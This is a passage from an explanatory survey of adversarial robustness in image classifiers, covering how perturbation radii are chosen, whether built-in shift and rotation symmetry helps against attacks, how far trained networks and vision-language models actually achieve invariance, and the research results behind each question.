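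A larger sample can also contain closer pairs. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, used 10,000 images from each of several datasets and found smallest distances of 0.88 for MNIST and 0.27 for CIFAR-10, both larger than in the full training sets. For German traffic signs, the smallest distance was 0.07. Half of that is 0.035, barely above the standard CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255 (0.031).

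Risse and colleagues found no stated reasons for the usual radii, although the choice can change which defence looks best. Among four defences on CIFAR-10, adversarial training had the lowest error under attack at 1/255 (38%) and the highest at 8/255 (92%).

A safe radius also doesn't guarantee that training will succeed at that radius. In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) rounded every MNIST pixel to black or white, which hardly changes how the digits look. One certified training method had a provable error of 3.00% on the rounded digits, compared with 37.70% on the originals. They considered whether the distance between classes explained the difference but reached no definite answer.

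*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) used human labellers to check the standard CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255, which is less than a third of the 0.106 that the distance test permits. The paper's best network withstood a standard set of attacks on 73.71% of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked images that fooled the network.

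An image counted as valid if at least two of the four labellers gave it the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images. In 39% of these, or about 284, the network and most of the labellers chose the same new class, but the benchmark had counted the network's answer as an error. A certificate for the original label would have been worse than no certificate on these images.

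Without the invalid images, the network's accuracy under attack rises from 73.71% to 79.49%. The human labellers would score about 90% on the full set if they were right on every attacked image that the network got right. Nobody tested that assumption, and the panel was small, with three labellers from the research team. But the study is direct evidence that labels can change at a radius that researchers had treated as harmless.

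### Definitions that take the label into account

Recent work states the label condition more openly. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls it a "subtle underlying assumption" of the usual definition. The paper replaces the ball with a model of natural variation, such as changes in the background colour of a digit, so the result depends on whether that model preserves labels. *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026) lets the attacker change an input only in directions that leave the true label unchanged. It can do this because it studies a mathematical problem where a single known direction determines the label, but nobody has such a formula for photographs.

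Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, estimate the dangerous directions from labelled data. For an image x, they draw a line to each of a set of training images x̃ from other classes. The threat of a perturbation δ is

$$\max_{\tilde{x}} \; \frac{\max(\langle \delta, u \rangle,\, 0)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \tilde{x} - x \rVert},$$

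where u is the direction from x to x̃ and ⟨δ, u⟩ is how far δ moves along it. Suppose the only such image is 10 units away. A perturbation of 4 straight towards it has a threat of 4/5 = 0.8, while a perturbation of 20 at a right angle to that line has a threat of 0. The permitted region therefore has a different shape around each image and can include very large changes.

They tested the measure on ImageNet with 150 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and fog. A limit on the threat could admit most corruptions while excluding the differences between photographs of different classes, which no limit on the largest pixel change could do. But replacing one photograph with another is a much cruder change than the edits in the MNIST study. If a black-and-white digit moves 40% of the way towards a stored digit of another class, its threat in that direction is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. A limit of 1 would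 permit this change unless the threat in another direction exceeded 1, although people often relabelled digits after changes of this size.

*Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani and colleagues, 2026) also uses nearby data to shape the certified region, but without labels. The method finds the 500 training images closest to an input and measures how much they vary in each direction. It adds more noise in directions where they vary more, so the region becomes an ellipsoid instead of a ball. If the neighbours have a standard deviation of 3 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a certificate with radius 0.64 in the rescaled space extends 1.92 in the first direction and 0.064 in the second.

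They tested a classifier that decides whether a person in a photograph is smiling. At a noise setting of σ = 0.5, certified accuracy was 92% with the ellipsoid and 45% with the ordinary ball. The results aren't directly comparable, because the ellipsoid method multiplies σ by the local spread of the data, so the same setting produces a different amount of noise. The method also ignores labels when it chooses neighbours. If some neighbours smile and others don't, smiling is one of the directions in which they vary, and the ellipsoid may extend far enough along it to certify "smiling" for a face that no longer smiles.

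## Does building symmetry into a network make it harder to attack?

An attacker gains nothing by applying a transformation that never changes the network's output. But most attacks make small pixel changes that are not symmetries, such as brightening some pixels and darkening others. Researchers disagree about whether building in symmetry helps against these attacks.

### Attacks that use the symmetry itself

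*Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* (2026) tested AF-XCiT, an image network designed to ignore shifts, on ImageNet. The attacker searched for a damaging shift of each photograph. Pixels pushed off one edge reappeared at the opposite edge. The strictly invariant network withstood these shifts much better than a version with positional encoding, which adds information about where each part of the image is.

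A built-in symmetry can also help against transformations that it doesn't cover. Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018), in *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*, compared an ordinary 44-layer network with an equally large one that is equivariant to quarter-turns and reflections. On CIFAR-10, rotations of up to 10 degrees fooled the ordinary network in 77.9% of attempts and the equivariant one in 52.1%. But on MNIST, a network built to handle rotations by any angle was fooled in 4.8% of attempts, compared with 1.2% for an ordinary one.

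Equivariance added no significant robustness against pixel changes. Dumont and colleagues attacked the networks with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. Both attacks fooled almost all the networks completely.

### Equal gradients along an orbit

*Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* reaches the opposite conclusion, partly on the basis of a theorem about gradients. Let m(x) be the gap between the score of the predicted class and that of another class. Its gradient ∇m(x) shows how fast the gap changes as the pixels change. If the network is invariant under a transformation g, then m(g·x) = m(x) for every x. A quarter-turn only reorders the pixels, so differentiating both sides gives

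$$\nabla m(g \cdot x) = g \cdot \nabla m(x), \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \lVert \nabla m(g \cdot x) \rVert = \lVert \nabla m(x) \rVert.$$

The gradient at the rotated image is the original image's gradient, rotated, so the two gradients have the same length. The theorem also covers other ways of measuring length if g preserves them. Quarter-turns always do, but other rotations may not. For example, turning the point (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), which raises the sum of the coordinates from 1 to 1.41.

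Equal gradients can still be large. On the two spheres with radii 1 and 1.3, a classifier that switches from "inner" to "outer" at radius 1.001 is exactly rotation-invariant and makes no errors on either sphere, but every point on the inner sphere is only 0.001 from the decision boundary.

The same symmetry also lets an attacker turn an adversarial example for one image into one for every image in its orbit. Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021) point out in *Can we have it all?* that if a perturbation fools an invariant classifier at x, the rotated perturbation fools it at the rotated image.

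*Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* concludes in a second theorem that the gradient varies much less under perturbations along the orbit than under perturbations at right angles to it. According to the proof, "the equivariant structure offers no constraint on the variation of the gradient" in the other directions, which are nearly all the directions available to an attacker. Rotating a CIFAR-10 image continuously would trace a single curve through the 3,072-dimensional space of its pixel values. With only quarter-turns, the orbit is four separate images, so there is no direction along it.

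The paper's robustness radii are not certificates, because they come from CLEVER, which only estimates the steepest gradient nearby. For example, if the gap m(x) is 1 and CLEVER estimates a steepest gradient of 2, the radius is 0.5. If the steepest gradient is actually 10, the guaranteed radius is only 0.1.

### Results that rival adversarial training

*Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* also tested several network designs on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. In the parallel design, the image passes through separate branches whose outputs are joined. One branch uses ordinary convolutions, which apply the same small filters at every position. A second also applies each filter in four orientations, and a third processes resized copies of the image. The cascaded design applies ordinary and equivariant layers in sequence.

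The main attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), a many-step version of FGSM that keeps the total change within r. On CIFAR-100 with r = 0.01 per pixel, accuracy under PGD was as follows.

| Network | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.49% |
| Parallel, with resizing branch | 21.34% |
| Parallel, with rotation branch | 24.72% |
| Parallel, with both | 29.62% |

The gradient theorem can't explain these gains. The parallel networks keep an ordinary branch, so they are not rotation-invariant as a whole, and resizing doesn't preserve lengths as the theorem requires. The paper instead suggests that averaging over several sizes smooths the gradients. But a ten-layer version that combined the same three branches with a weighted sum had close to zero accuracy under PGD at the larger radii. The cascaded design did equally badly.

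The parallel design's advantage also depended on the images. CIFAR-10C contains CIFAR-10 images with 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and noise. With an additional perturbation of 0.01, the ordinary network averaged 7.28% accuracy, the network with a rotation branch averaged 13.59%, and the network with both extra branches averaged 2.95%.

Fully equivariant networks, in which every convolution is equivariant to quarter-turns, fit the theorem better. A ten-layer network of this kind, trained without adversarial examples, had 52.37% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD at r = 0.03, compared with 54.0% for an adversarially trained ordinary network. At r = 0.05, the equivariant network was less accurate under PGD (37.80% against 42.1%) but more accurate under the weaker FGSM attack (60.23% against 57.3%).

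These results are surprisingly good for a network without adversarial training. Kamath and colleagues tested two ordinary architectures, VGG16 and ResNet18, at nearly the same radius. The ResNet18 figures are in their *Supplementary Material*.

| Network | Adversarial training | r | Accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully equivariant, ten layers | No | 0.03 | 52.37% |
| VGG16 | No | 0.031 | 0.05% |
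| ResNet18 | No | 0.031 | 0.00% |
| VGG16 | Yes | 0.031 | 44.88% |
| ResNet18 | Yes | 0.031 | 47.67% |

If quarter-turn symmetry alone could raise accuracy from about zero to 52%, Dumont and colleagues should have seen some of the effect in their equivariant network. A weak attack could explain the difference. *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* reports only FGSM and PGD, and doesn't give the number of PGD steps. PGD can miss nearby errors when a network's gradients are a poor guide to their direction.

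The units could also differ. Many programs standardise pixel values before training. If a program divides them by 0.25 and then applies a perturbation of 0.03, the change on the original scale is only 0.0075.

Kamath and colleagues checked their own attack by increasing it from 10 to 100 steps, which lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained VGG16 only from 45.05% to 43.26%. The equivariant networks should be tested the same way, and also with attacks that don't use gradients. Until they are, the 52% is weak evidence that symmetry protects against small perturbations.

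### One pixel in 784

In *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) argue that symmetry can make a network easier to attack. Their task has two classes with one image in each. Both images are grey (0 at every pixel) except for one pixel, which is white (+1) in one image and black (−1) in the other. The label must stay the same when the image is shifted, with pixels wrapping around the edges.

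A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds the results and checks the sign of the total. If the dots always appear at the same position, it can put all its weight on that pixel. Each image is then a straight-line distance of 1 from the decision boundary.

A shift-invariant linear classifier has to recognise the white dot at all d positions. The distance from a white-dot image to the boundary is the weight at the dot's position, if we scale the weights so that their squares add up to 1. The smallest of d such weights can't exceed 1/√d, and it reaches this value only when all the weights are equal. The best classifier therefore uses the sum of the pixels, and its distance to the boundary is

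$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{784}} \approx 0.036$$

for an image of 28 by 28 pixels. To attack it, one can darken every pixel by slightly more than 1/784, or about 0.0013. The white dot hardly changes, but the sum falls from 1 to just below 0 and the classifier answers "black".

Invariance alone doesn't cause this weakness. A nearest-neighbour rule that compares the input with every shifted copy of both images is also shift-invariant. In this task, it amounts to finding the pixel farthest from grey and checking whether it is white or black. The cheapest attack lowers the white pixel from 1 to 0.5 and another pixel from 0 to −0.5, which is a total change of

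$$\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.5^2} = \frac{\sqrt{2}}{2} \approx 0.71.$$

This is about 20 times the linear classifier's distance, and it doesn't shrink as the image grows. No classifier that gets every shifted copy right can guarantee a larger distance, because a white dot and a black dot at different positions are only √2 apart.

Even the best invariant rule has a distance of 0.71, down from 1, because its task is harder. The linear classifier with a distance of 1 uses a single pixel and can't classify a dot anywhere else. The much larger fall to 0.036 comes from requiring the classifier to be both invariant and linear.

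Training may lead a neural network to classify by the pixel sum, even though the network can compute nonlinear functions. Singla and colleagues prove that this happens for an infinitely wide, two-layer convolutional network that has no bias terms (constants added to each unit's input) and averages over all positions at the end. They also trained a real network that didn't meet all the proof's assumptions, and the distance from an input to an adversarial example was again about 1/√d. For a fully connected network, which has separate weights for every pixel, the distance was close to 1.

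A convolutional network with bias terms can represent a much better rule:

$$s(x) = \sum_i \max(x_i - 0.5,\ 0) \;-\; \sum_i \max(-x_i - 0.5,\ 0).$$

Small changes to grey pixels don't affect this score, and a white-dot image must change by at least 0.71 for its score to become negative. The architecture therefore allows a robust solution, and the difficulty is getting training to find it.

### Networks with more and less shift invariance

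Singla and colleagues found the same pattern on real images. Shift-invariant convolutional networks and fully connected networks had similar accuracy on unaltered images from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, but the fully connected networks withstood attacks better.

A more controlled comparison used MNIST networks with the same number and size of filters and varied only the padding around the image. With no padding, each filter covered the whole image in a single position, which made the network fully connected. With 28 pixels of padding, the filters could move across the image. The share of random shifts that left the label unchanged rose from 18.06% to 97.80%, and robustness declined as invariance increased. This comparison rules out many other differences between architectures as the cause. But MNIST's digits are centred, so accuracy on the original test set doesn't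 measure the invariant networks' ability to recognise digits elsewhere in the image.

Larger networks provide less direct evidence because their architectures differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of invariance. On ImageNet, AlexNet, an early convolutional network, gave two shifted copies of a photograph the same label 78.11% of the time, compared with more than 85% for the other convolutional networks. It was also the most robust of the convolutional networks. Two vision transformers, which have no built-in shift invariance, gave the copies the same label 78.06% and 83.51% of the time. Both were more robust than two convolutional networks with rates of 87.23% and 88.31%.

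### Does learning rotations cost robustness?

Kamath and colleagues changed the training data instead of the architecture. They trained networks on randomly rotated images and increased the range of angles in stages. As the networks became more invariant to rotation, they became easier to attack with small pixel changes. On MNIST, an ordinary convolutional network's accuracy under PGD fell from around 65% with no rotations to 20% with rotations of up to 180 degrees in either direction. The average distance from the images to the decision boundary, estimated with DeepFool, fell from about 5 to less than 4. Rotations of 180 degrees turn some 6s into 9s, so part of this drop in robustness may come from training on a symmetry that the digit labels don't have.

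Networks with built-in quarter-turn equivariance showed the same decline, so building in the symmetry doesn't prevent it. But the experiment varied the training images, so it doesn't show that the symmetry causes the decline.

The researchers then combined rotations with adversarial training on CIFAR-10, using PGD or TRADES. The table gives results for VGG16 at r = 8/255. The last column is accuracy under attack divided by accuracy on unaltered images, which is roughly the share of correctly labelled images that withstand the attack.

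| Training | Accuracy, rotated images | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy under attack | Share that withstand attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, no rotations | 33.07% | 80.08% | 44.88% | 56% |
| PGD, up to ±180° | 53.69% | 54.60% | 32.79% | 60% |
| TRADES, no rotations | 32.20% | 79.35% | 46.90% | 59% |
| TRADES, up to ±180° | 61.85% | 62.38% | 29.93% | 48% |

Rotations lowered accuracy under attack by 12 percentage points with PGD training and by 17 with TRADES. With PGD training, accuracy fell because the network became worse at classifying images even without an attack, and the images it still classified correctly were slightly harder to attack than before. Only the TRADES figures suggest a loss of robustness beyond this loss of ordinary accuracy.

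Training in sequence for robustness to rotations and to attacks failed. A network trained on rotated images and then adversarially ended with 33.19% accuracy on rotated images, about the same as one never trained on them. In the reverse order, accuracy under attack fell to zero. An exact built-in symmetry has an advantage here because later training can't remove it.

Gradually increasing the angles and the perturbation size worked better. After initial training on rotations, this method reached 63.04% on rotated images and 37.16% under attack, beating ordinary PGD training with rotations on both measures. The training method therefore caused part of the apparent trade-off, but some of it remained. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) similarly found that its best combined training against both kinds of attack mostly fell short of models trained against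 only one kind.

Kamath and colleagues also prove a trade-off in a mathematical task with two classes. One feature matches the label with probability p, and the attacker can't flip it. The other features are individually weak but highly accurate together, and tiny changes can reverse them all. If a classifier has accuracy a on randomly rotated inputs, where a rotation rearranges the weak features, its accuracy under attack is at most

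$$1 - \frac{1-p}{p}\,a.$$

For p = 0.6 and a = 90%, the limit is 40%. But the proof gives the same limit when a is the accuracy on unrotated inputs. The theorem therefore describes a conflict between accuracy and robustness in this task, whether or not the classifier has any symmetry.

Position matters more in a task from *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019). The task has one reliable feature, which an attacker can move to any of 49 positions by shifting the image up to 3 pixels in each direction. A classifier can resist these shifts by ignoring all 49 positions, but then it must rely on weak features that small pixel changes can reverse. The paper proves that robustness to both kinds of attack is nearly impossible on this task. In the single-pixel task, by contrast, the dot stands out against a blank background, so a classifier can find it wherever it is.

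### Fragile and robust invariant features

Building a symmetry into a network restricts it to features that the transformation leaves unchanged, and some of these are much easier to attack than others. Singla and colleagues showed this with two artificial datasets of signals containing 2,000 numbers each. One dataset had random signals at right angles to one another, and the other had waves, with odd frequencies in one class and even frequencies in the other. With 50 signals per class, the average distance to an adversarial example was as follows:

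| Data | Fully connected network | Shift-invariant network |
|---|---|---|
| Random signals | 0.113 | 0.033 |
| Waves | 0.129 | 0.272 |

Shifting a wave doesn't change its frequency, so the shifted copies of the two classes stay well apart. The numbers in each wave also add up to zero, so their sum can't distinguish the classes. In this case, the shift-invariant network was about twice as robust as the fully connected one.

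A fragile feature similar to the pixel sum appears in rotation-equivariant models. *Feature-level analysis and adversarial transfer in rotationally equivariant quantum machine learning* (Krumtünger, Sevior and Usman, 2026) studies a model that samples an image along concentric rings and processes the values with a quantum circuit. Its predictions can depend only on statistics that stay the same when the rings rotate together, such as the average brightness of each ring. If a ring has 64 samples, random changes of ±0.01 typically move its average by only 0.00125, but an attacker who brightens every sample by 0.01 moves it by 0.01.

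The attackers in this study had no access to the quantum model. They trained an ordinary classifier on the same kind of data, attacked that classifier, and used the altered images against the quantum model. The attacks often transferred because the quantum model relied on ring averages, more so on some datasets than others. When Krumtünger and colleagues blocked the part of the model that carries these averages, the model kept its rotation symmetry and became substantially more robust.

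## Do trained networks have the invariances the argument needs?

Gal and Smith's idealised network correctly classifies every label-preserving copy of every training image. A network violates this condition if even one label-preserving shift changes its prediction, because it must then be wrong on at least one of the two images. A test that applies random shifts and reports how often the prediction changes can therefore make a network look much closer to the ideal than it is.

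Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, measure average and worst-case behaviour separately. Write T_Δ(x) for the image x shifted by Δ, and count 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false:

$$\text{average consistency} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\Delta}\big[f(T_\Delta(x)) = f(x)\big], \qquad \text{worst-case consistency} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\min_{\Delta}\,\big(f(T_\Delta(x)) = f(x)\big)\Big].$$

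The theorem requires worst-case consistency, which can be much lower than average consistency. For example, if a network changes its label on every image at exactly one of eight possible shifts, its average consistency is 87.5% but its worst-case consistency is zero.

### Shifts of a single pixel

In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) tested six convolutional networks on 1,000 random ImageNet photographs. In one test, they cut a random square out of each photograph, resized it to fit the network, and then moved the square by one pixel. In another, they shrank the photograph to about 100 pixels, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel. People couldn't see the difference, but the network's label changed up to about 30% of the time.

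For three networks from the PyTorch software library, the label changed on 6–7% of images in the first test and 18–20% in the second. These are averages, because the researchers applied one shift to each image instead of searching for the most harmful one.

### Subsampling and image borders

A convolution applies the same filter at every position, so when an object moves one pixel, the filter's responses move with it, and their sum over all positions stays the same. Azulay and Weiss point out that a network made only of such steps would be fully shift-invariant. But most networks also subsample, for example by keeping only every second response, which saves a lot of computation.

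The following example, adapted from theirs, starts with a filter that responds at one position in a row of seven.

| Step | Original | Shifted by one pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 (total 1) | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 (total 1) |
| Keep every second response | 0 0 0 0 (total 0) | 0 1 0 0 (total 1) |
| Or blur first, then keep every second | 0 4 4 0 (total 8) | 1 6 1 0 (total 8) |
| After blurring, subtract 5 and apply a ReLU | 0 0 0 0 (total 0) | 0 1 0 0 (total 1) |

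Without blurring, subsampling misses the response in one image and keeps it in the other. This is aliasing. The coarser grid can't represent the fine detail, so the detail disappears or turns into a false pattern. Blurring first makes the totals equal, but the ReLU in the next layer makes them differ again, and the effect builds up over many layers. InceptionResNetV2, one of the tested networks, subsamples by a factor of 60 in each direction, so exact invariance is certain for only about one in 3,600 shifts.

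Image borders can also break shift invariance. When a camera turns slightly, one column of pixels leaves the picture and a new one enters on the other side. The two photographs contain different information, so even a network without aliasing can respond to them differently. Much of the theory avoids this problem by using cyclic shifts, in which the pixels that leave on one side reappear on the other.

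Shifman and Weiss tested the AFC network, whose output provably stays the same under cyclic shifts. They simulated a moving camera by taking slightly different 224-pixel crops of each 256-pixel photograph. AFC's label changed under some one-pixel shift of the crop for 2.7% of the images, and under some shift of up to nine pixels for 12.3%.

### What augmentation teaches

Developers usually train image networks on randomly shifted and resized crops, but Azulay and Weiss explain that this doesn't guarantee the networks will learn the invariance that the architecture lacks. The training loss depends only on the network's answers for the training images and their copies. A network can therefore achieve a perfect score by giving the same answer when those images are shifted, even if its answers change when a different kind of picture is shifted.

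Photographers' habits make the training images unusually alike. Nearly all the Tibetan terriers in ImageNet are close-ups with the face in the centre. When a test image closely resembled its ten nearest training images, a one-pixel shift almost never changed the network's label. For the least typical images, the label changed nearly 30% of the time, even though the researchers shifted them in the same way as in training. The label also changed more often when the photographs were smaller, about 30% of the time for those shrunk to 100 pixels, compared with about 10% for those pasted in at close to the usual size.

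If shifts are the only transformations considered, Gal and Smith's definition requires only this partial invariance, because their enlarged training set contains only shifted copies of training images. But coverage depends on how the network behaves on new photographs, most of which are not shifted copies of training images. A network with partial invariance may classify a new photograph correctly in one position and wrongly in the next.

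### Larger networks and more data

Some researchers expected huge training sets to solve the problem. Shifman and Weiss tested this with OpenCLIP, which learned from two billion captioned images, and DINOv2, which learned from a very large collection of unlabeled images. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs in which the main object stays visible in every crop.

| Network | Accuracy | Average consistency, 1 pixel | Worst case, 1 pixel | Average consistency, 9 pixels | Worst case, 9 pixels |
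|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.74% | 94.50% | 86.45% | 91.60% | 69.78% |
| OpenCLIP | 69.33% | 94.44% | 85.37% | 90.54% | 65.25% |
| DINOv2 | 84.11% | 97.60% | 93.45% | 95.87% | 84.16% |
| AFC | 74.91% | 99.05% | 97.28% | 96.57% | 87.67% |

When images are shifted by up to nine pixels, DINOv2 predicts the same label about 96% of the time on average, but for nearly 16% of the images, at least one shift changes the label. AFC, which has built-in protection against cyclic shifts, is more consistent than DINOv2 but less accurate.

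The paper's abstract says that a one-pixel shift significantly changes how the best networks represent about 40% of images. To measure this, the researchers used each network's features to find the most similar picture among 1,300 others of the same class, and counted how often some one-pixel shift led to a different picture. That happened for 38% of images with DINOv2 and 43% with OpenCLIP. The label can easily stay the same when the most similar picture changes, so the lower figures in the table are the relevant ones for the theorem.

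### Measuring small changes with Lie derivatives

Counting changed labels misses smaller failures. Suppose a model abstains unless one label has a probability above 0.9. If a shift lowers the probability of "dog" from 0.95 to 0.7, "dog" is still the most probable label, but the model now abstains. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measure how fast the output itself changes. If T_t shifts an image by a distance t, the Lie derivative of a classifier f that ought to be invariant is

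$$\mathcal{L}f(x) = \frac{d}{dt}\, f(T_t(x))\,\Big|_{t=0}.$$

If shifting an image by 0.1 pixels lowers a probability from 0.90 to 0.89, the derivative is about −0.1 per pixel. When the output should move with the image, the researchers undo the shift in the output before taking the derivative. They square the derivative and average it over images to get a single error score. They can also divide the error among a network's layers, because Lie derivatives obey the chain rule.

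In convolutional networks, much of the error came from subsampling and nonlinear steps such as the ReLU. In vision transformers, the largest share came from the first step, which cuts the image into patches. Nonlinear steps can create detail too fine for the pixel grid, and tests that use only whole-pixel shifts miss the resulting aliasing.

The researchers compared 410 trained image classifiers. More accurate networks had lower invariance errors, and at equal accuracy, convolutional networks were not significantly more invariant to shifts than transformers. Blurring before subsampling reduced the errors less than a larger network, more data or a better training method could. But the errors were higher on test images than on training images, and higher still on medical images unlike anything in the training set. This agrees with the earlier finding about atypical photographs.

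Training can still nearly match a built-in symmetry on a narrow task. After further training on randomly rotated MNIST digits, a pretrained transformer had a test error of 1.14%, compared with 0.68% for the best network designed for rotations and 2.28% for an early one. These error rates are averages over random rotations. The Lie derivative score is also an average, and it covers only tiny transformations, so a shift of several pixels could still be harmful for a particular image even when the score is low.

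### Looking inside the network with SEIS

A hidden layer can respond to a transformation by losing information or by rearranging it. Lin, Farrahi and Cai (*SEIS*, 2026) use two scores to distinguish the two. They treat each position in a layer's feature map as a variable and compare each position's values for the original and transformed images. They use canonical correlation analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the weighted combinations of positions in the two maps that correlate most strongly.

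The equivariance score is the average of these correlations. The invariance score also requires each pair of combinations to give similar weights to the same positions. If a transformation moves every feature one position to the right, the equivariance score is high because all the information remains, but the invariance score is low because the information is in different positions.

The researchers trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with and without small random rotations, shifts and size changes. In the deepest layers, this augmentation raised the equivariance score from about 0.45 to 0.62 and the invariance score from about 0.28 to 0.41. Both scores have a maximum of 1, so the network learned only part of the invariance, even for the kind of transformation used in training.

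### A test that can rule out exact equivariance

Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, published a test in October 2026 that doesn't need to know how a layer's features should change. Take a set of images, and write yᵢ for the layer's features for image i and yᵢ′ for its features when that image is rotated. Then make a table K of the dot products yᵢ·yⱼ for all pairs of images, and a second table K′ from the rotated images. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) adjusts both tables for their averages, treats each as a long list of numbers, and computes the cosine of the angle between the lists:

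$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\langle \tilde K, \tilde K' \rangle}{\lVert \tilde K \rVert \, \lVert \tilde K' \rVert}.$$

If the layer is exactly equivariant, one fixed rule R turns the features of every image into those of its rotated copy, so yᵢ′ = Ryᵢ. Suppose R is an orthogonal matrix, meaning that it preserves lengths and angles. Then

$$(R y_i)\cdot(R y_j) = y_i^{\top} R^{\top} R\, y_j = y_i \cdot y_j.$$

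The two tables are identical, so the CKA is 1. If the CKA is below 1, no such R exists and the layer isn't exactly equivariant in this sense. This conclusion depends on R being orthogonal, because a layer could be exactly equivariant under a rule that stretches some features and shrinks others, and still have a CKA below 1.

A CKA of 1 doesn't prove equivariance, let alone invariance. Suppose a network's scores for "cat" and "dog" are (1, 0) for a cat and (0, 1) for a dog, and rotating each picture swaps its two scores. All the dot products stay the same, so the CKA is 1, but every label changes. The theorem requires the labels to stay the same, so this test can rule out a network but can't show that it satisfies the theorem's assumption.

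The researchers trained ordinary networks on six kinds of task, including recognising images and predicting fluid flow, with and without rotated copies of the training data. They repeated each experiment ten times. Augmentation raised the CKA of the final layer on most tasks, but not on colouring black-and-white photographs, perhaps because that task depends more on texture than on position. A separate comparison on point clouds shows how close augmentation came to exact symmetry. Lower values mean more equivariance in both columns.

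| Network | 1 − CKA | Lie derivative score |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly equivariant by design | 0.0000 | 0.9999 |
| Ordinary, with augmentation | 0.0087 | 0.3702 |
| Ordinary, without augmentation | 0.0425 | 0.6413 |
| Untrained | 0.4601 | 0.2518 |

Augmentation reduced the deviation from 1 by about 80%. The Lie derivative score ranks the exactly equivariant network last because it is based on the wrong rule for how that network's features should change. It ranks the untrained network first because that network's features hardly respond to the input. Schlesinger and colleagues found a similar fault in SEIS, whose equivariance score drops when a rotation also mixes a network's channels. These objections matter less for the comparison of 410 classifiers, because the class scores should simply stay the same.

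CKA has a limitation too, because it hardly responds to aliasing, one of the main reasons that convolutional networks lose their shift invariance. When the researchers subsampled a feature map without blurring, the true equivariance error rose by 62%, from 0.134 to 0.217, while the CKA went from 0.9994 to 0.9995.

### Models that answer questions about images

Vision-language models take an image and a question and reply in words. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) gave such models questions with a few fixed answers, then shifted each image cyclically by up to 16 pixels to either side. GPT-4o changed its answer on 8% of the shifted images, and at least one shift changed its answer for 19% of the original images. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figures were 7% and 17%.

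Each image was tested with only eight shifts, and testing more could only increase the 19% share of images affected. If each shift had independently had an 8% chance of changing GPT-4o's answer, about 49% of the images would have been affected, so the failures were concentrated in a minority of images. Rotations of 30 degrees in either direction affected 15–16% of images for both models, but the answers to some questions, such as whether a squirrel is climbing up, can depend on the rotation.

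Newer and larger models have the same weakness. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) found in *Same Answer, Different Representations* that cyclic shifts changed 6.2% of a small Qwen3-VL model's answers, and that 16.8% of images had at least one changed answer. Larger models were more accurate but no more stable. The shifts turned 694 correct answers into wrong ones and 618 wrong answers into correct ones, so comparing only total accuracy would have missed most of the changes. *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (2026) reports that slight changes in exposure can also alter the final answers of even frontier models.

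### Recognising a rotation is a different task

Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, showed models two images and asked whether rotating the first could produce the second. The table gives the share of true rotations that each model recognised. The characters come from 50 scripts, many of them rare.

| Model | Photographs | Handwritten characters |
|---|---|---|
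| GPT-5.2 | 99.00% | 70.19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.33% | 55.10% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 29.17% | 13.53% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.50% | 2.06% |

The models rarely mistook a different picture for a rotated copy, though GPT-5.2 did so for 19% of the unrelated characters. The weaker models answered "no" almost every time. Instructions made a large difference, and two worked examples raised GPT-5.2's recognition rate on Malayalam characters from 34% to 85%.

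The theorem needs a model to keep the same label when an image is rotated, which this task doesn't measure. All six models in the study named the object in the photographs correctly every time, including Qwen3-VL-8B, which recognised almost none of the rotations. But the naming test is also an imperfect measure of invariance, because the models saw the original next to the rotated copy and could have named the object from the original.

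Perfect invariance can make a rotation task impossible. In *RotBench* (2025), a model must classify an image as rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. A model whose features were the same in all four positions could do no better than chance, which is 25%.

OpenAI and Google have since released models that may do better than the ones in the table. In a more recent test, *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) asked vision-language models to pick the upside-down version of an image from four candidates. The models scored near or below the 25% expected from guessing.

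### Blurring, or choosing the same crop every time

The simplest remedy for aliasing is to stop subsampling. Azulay and Weiss trained a network without subsampling on CIFAR-10, and its output didn't change at all when they shifted small pictures on a black background. It was about 80% accurate, similar to a network with subsampling. Removing subsampling takes too much computation for large photographs.

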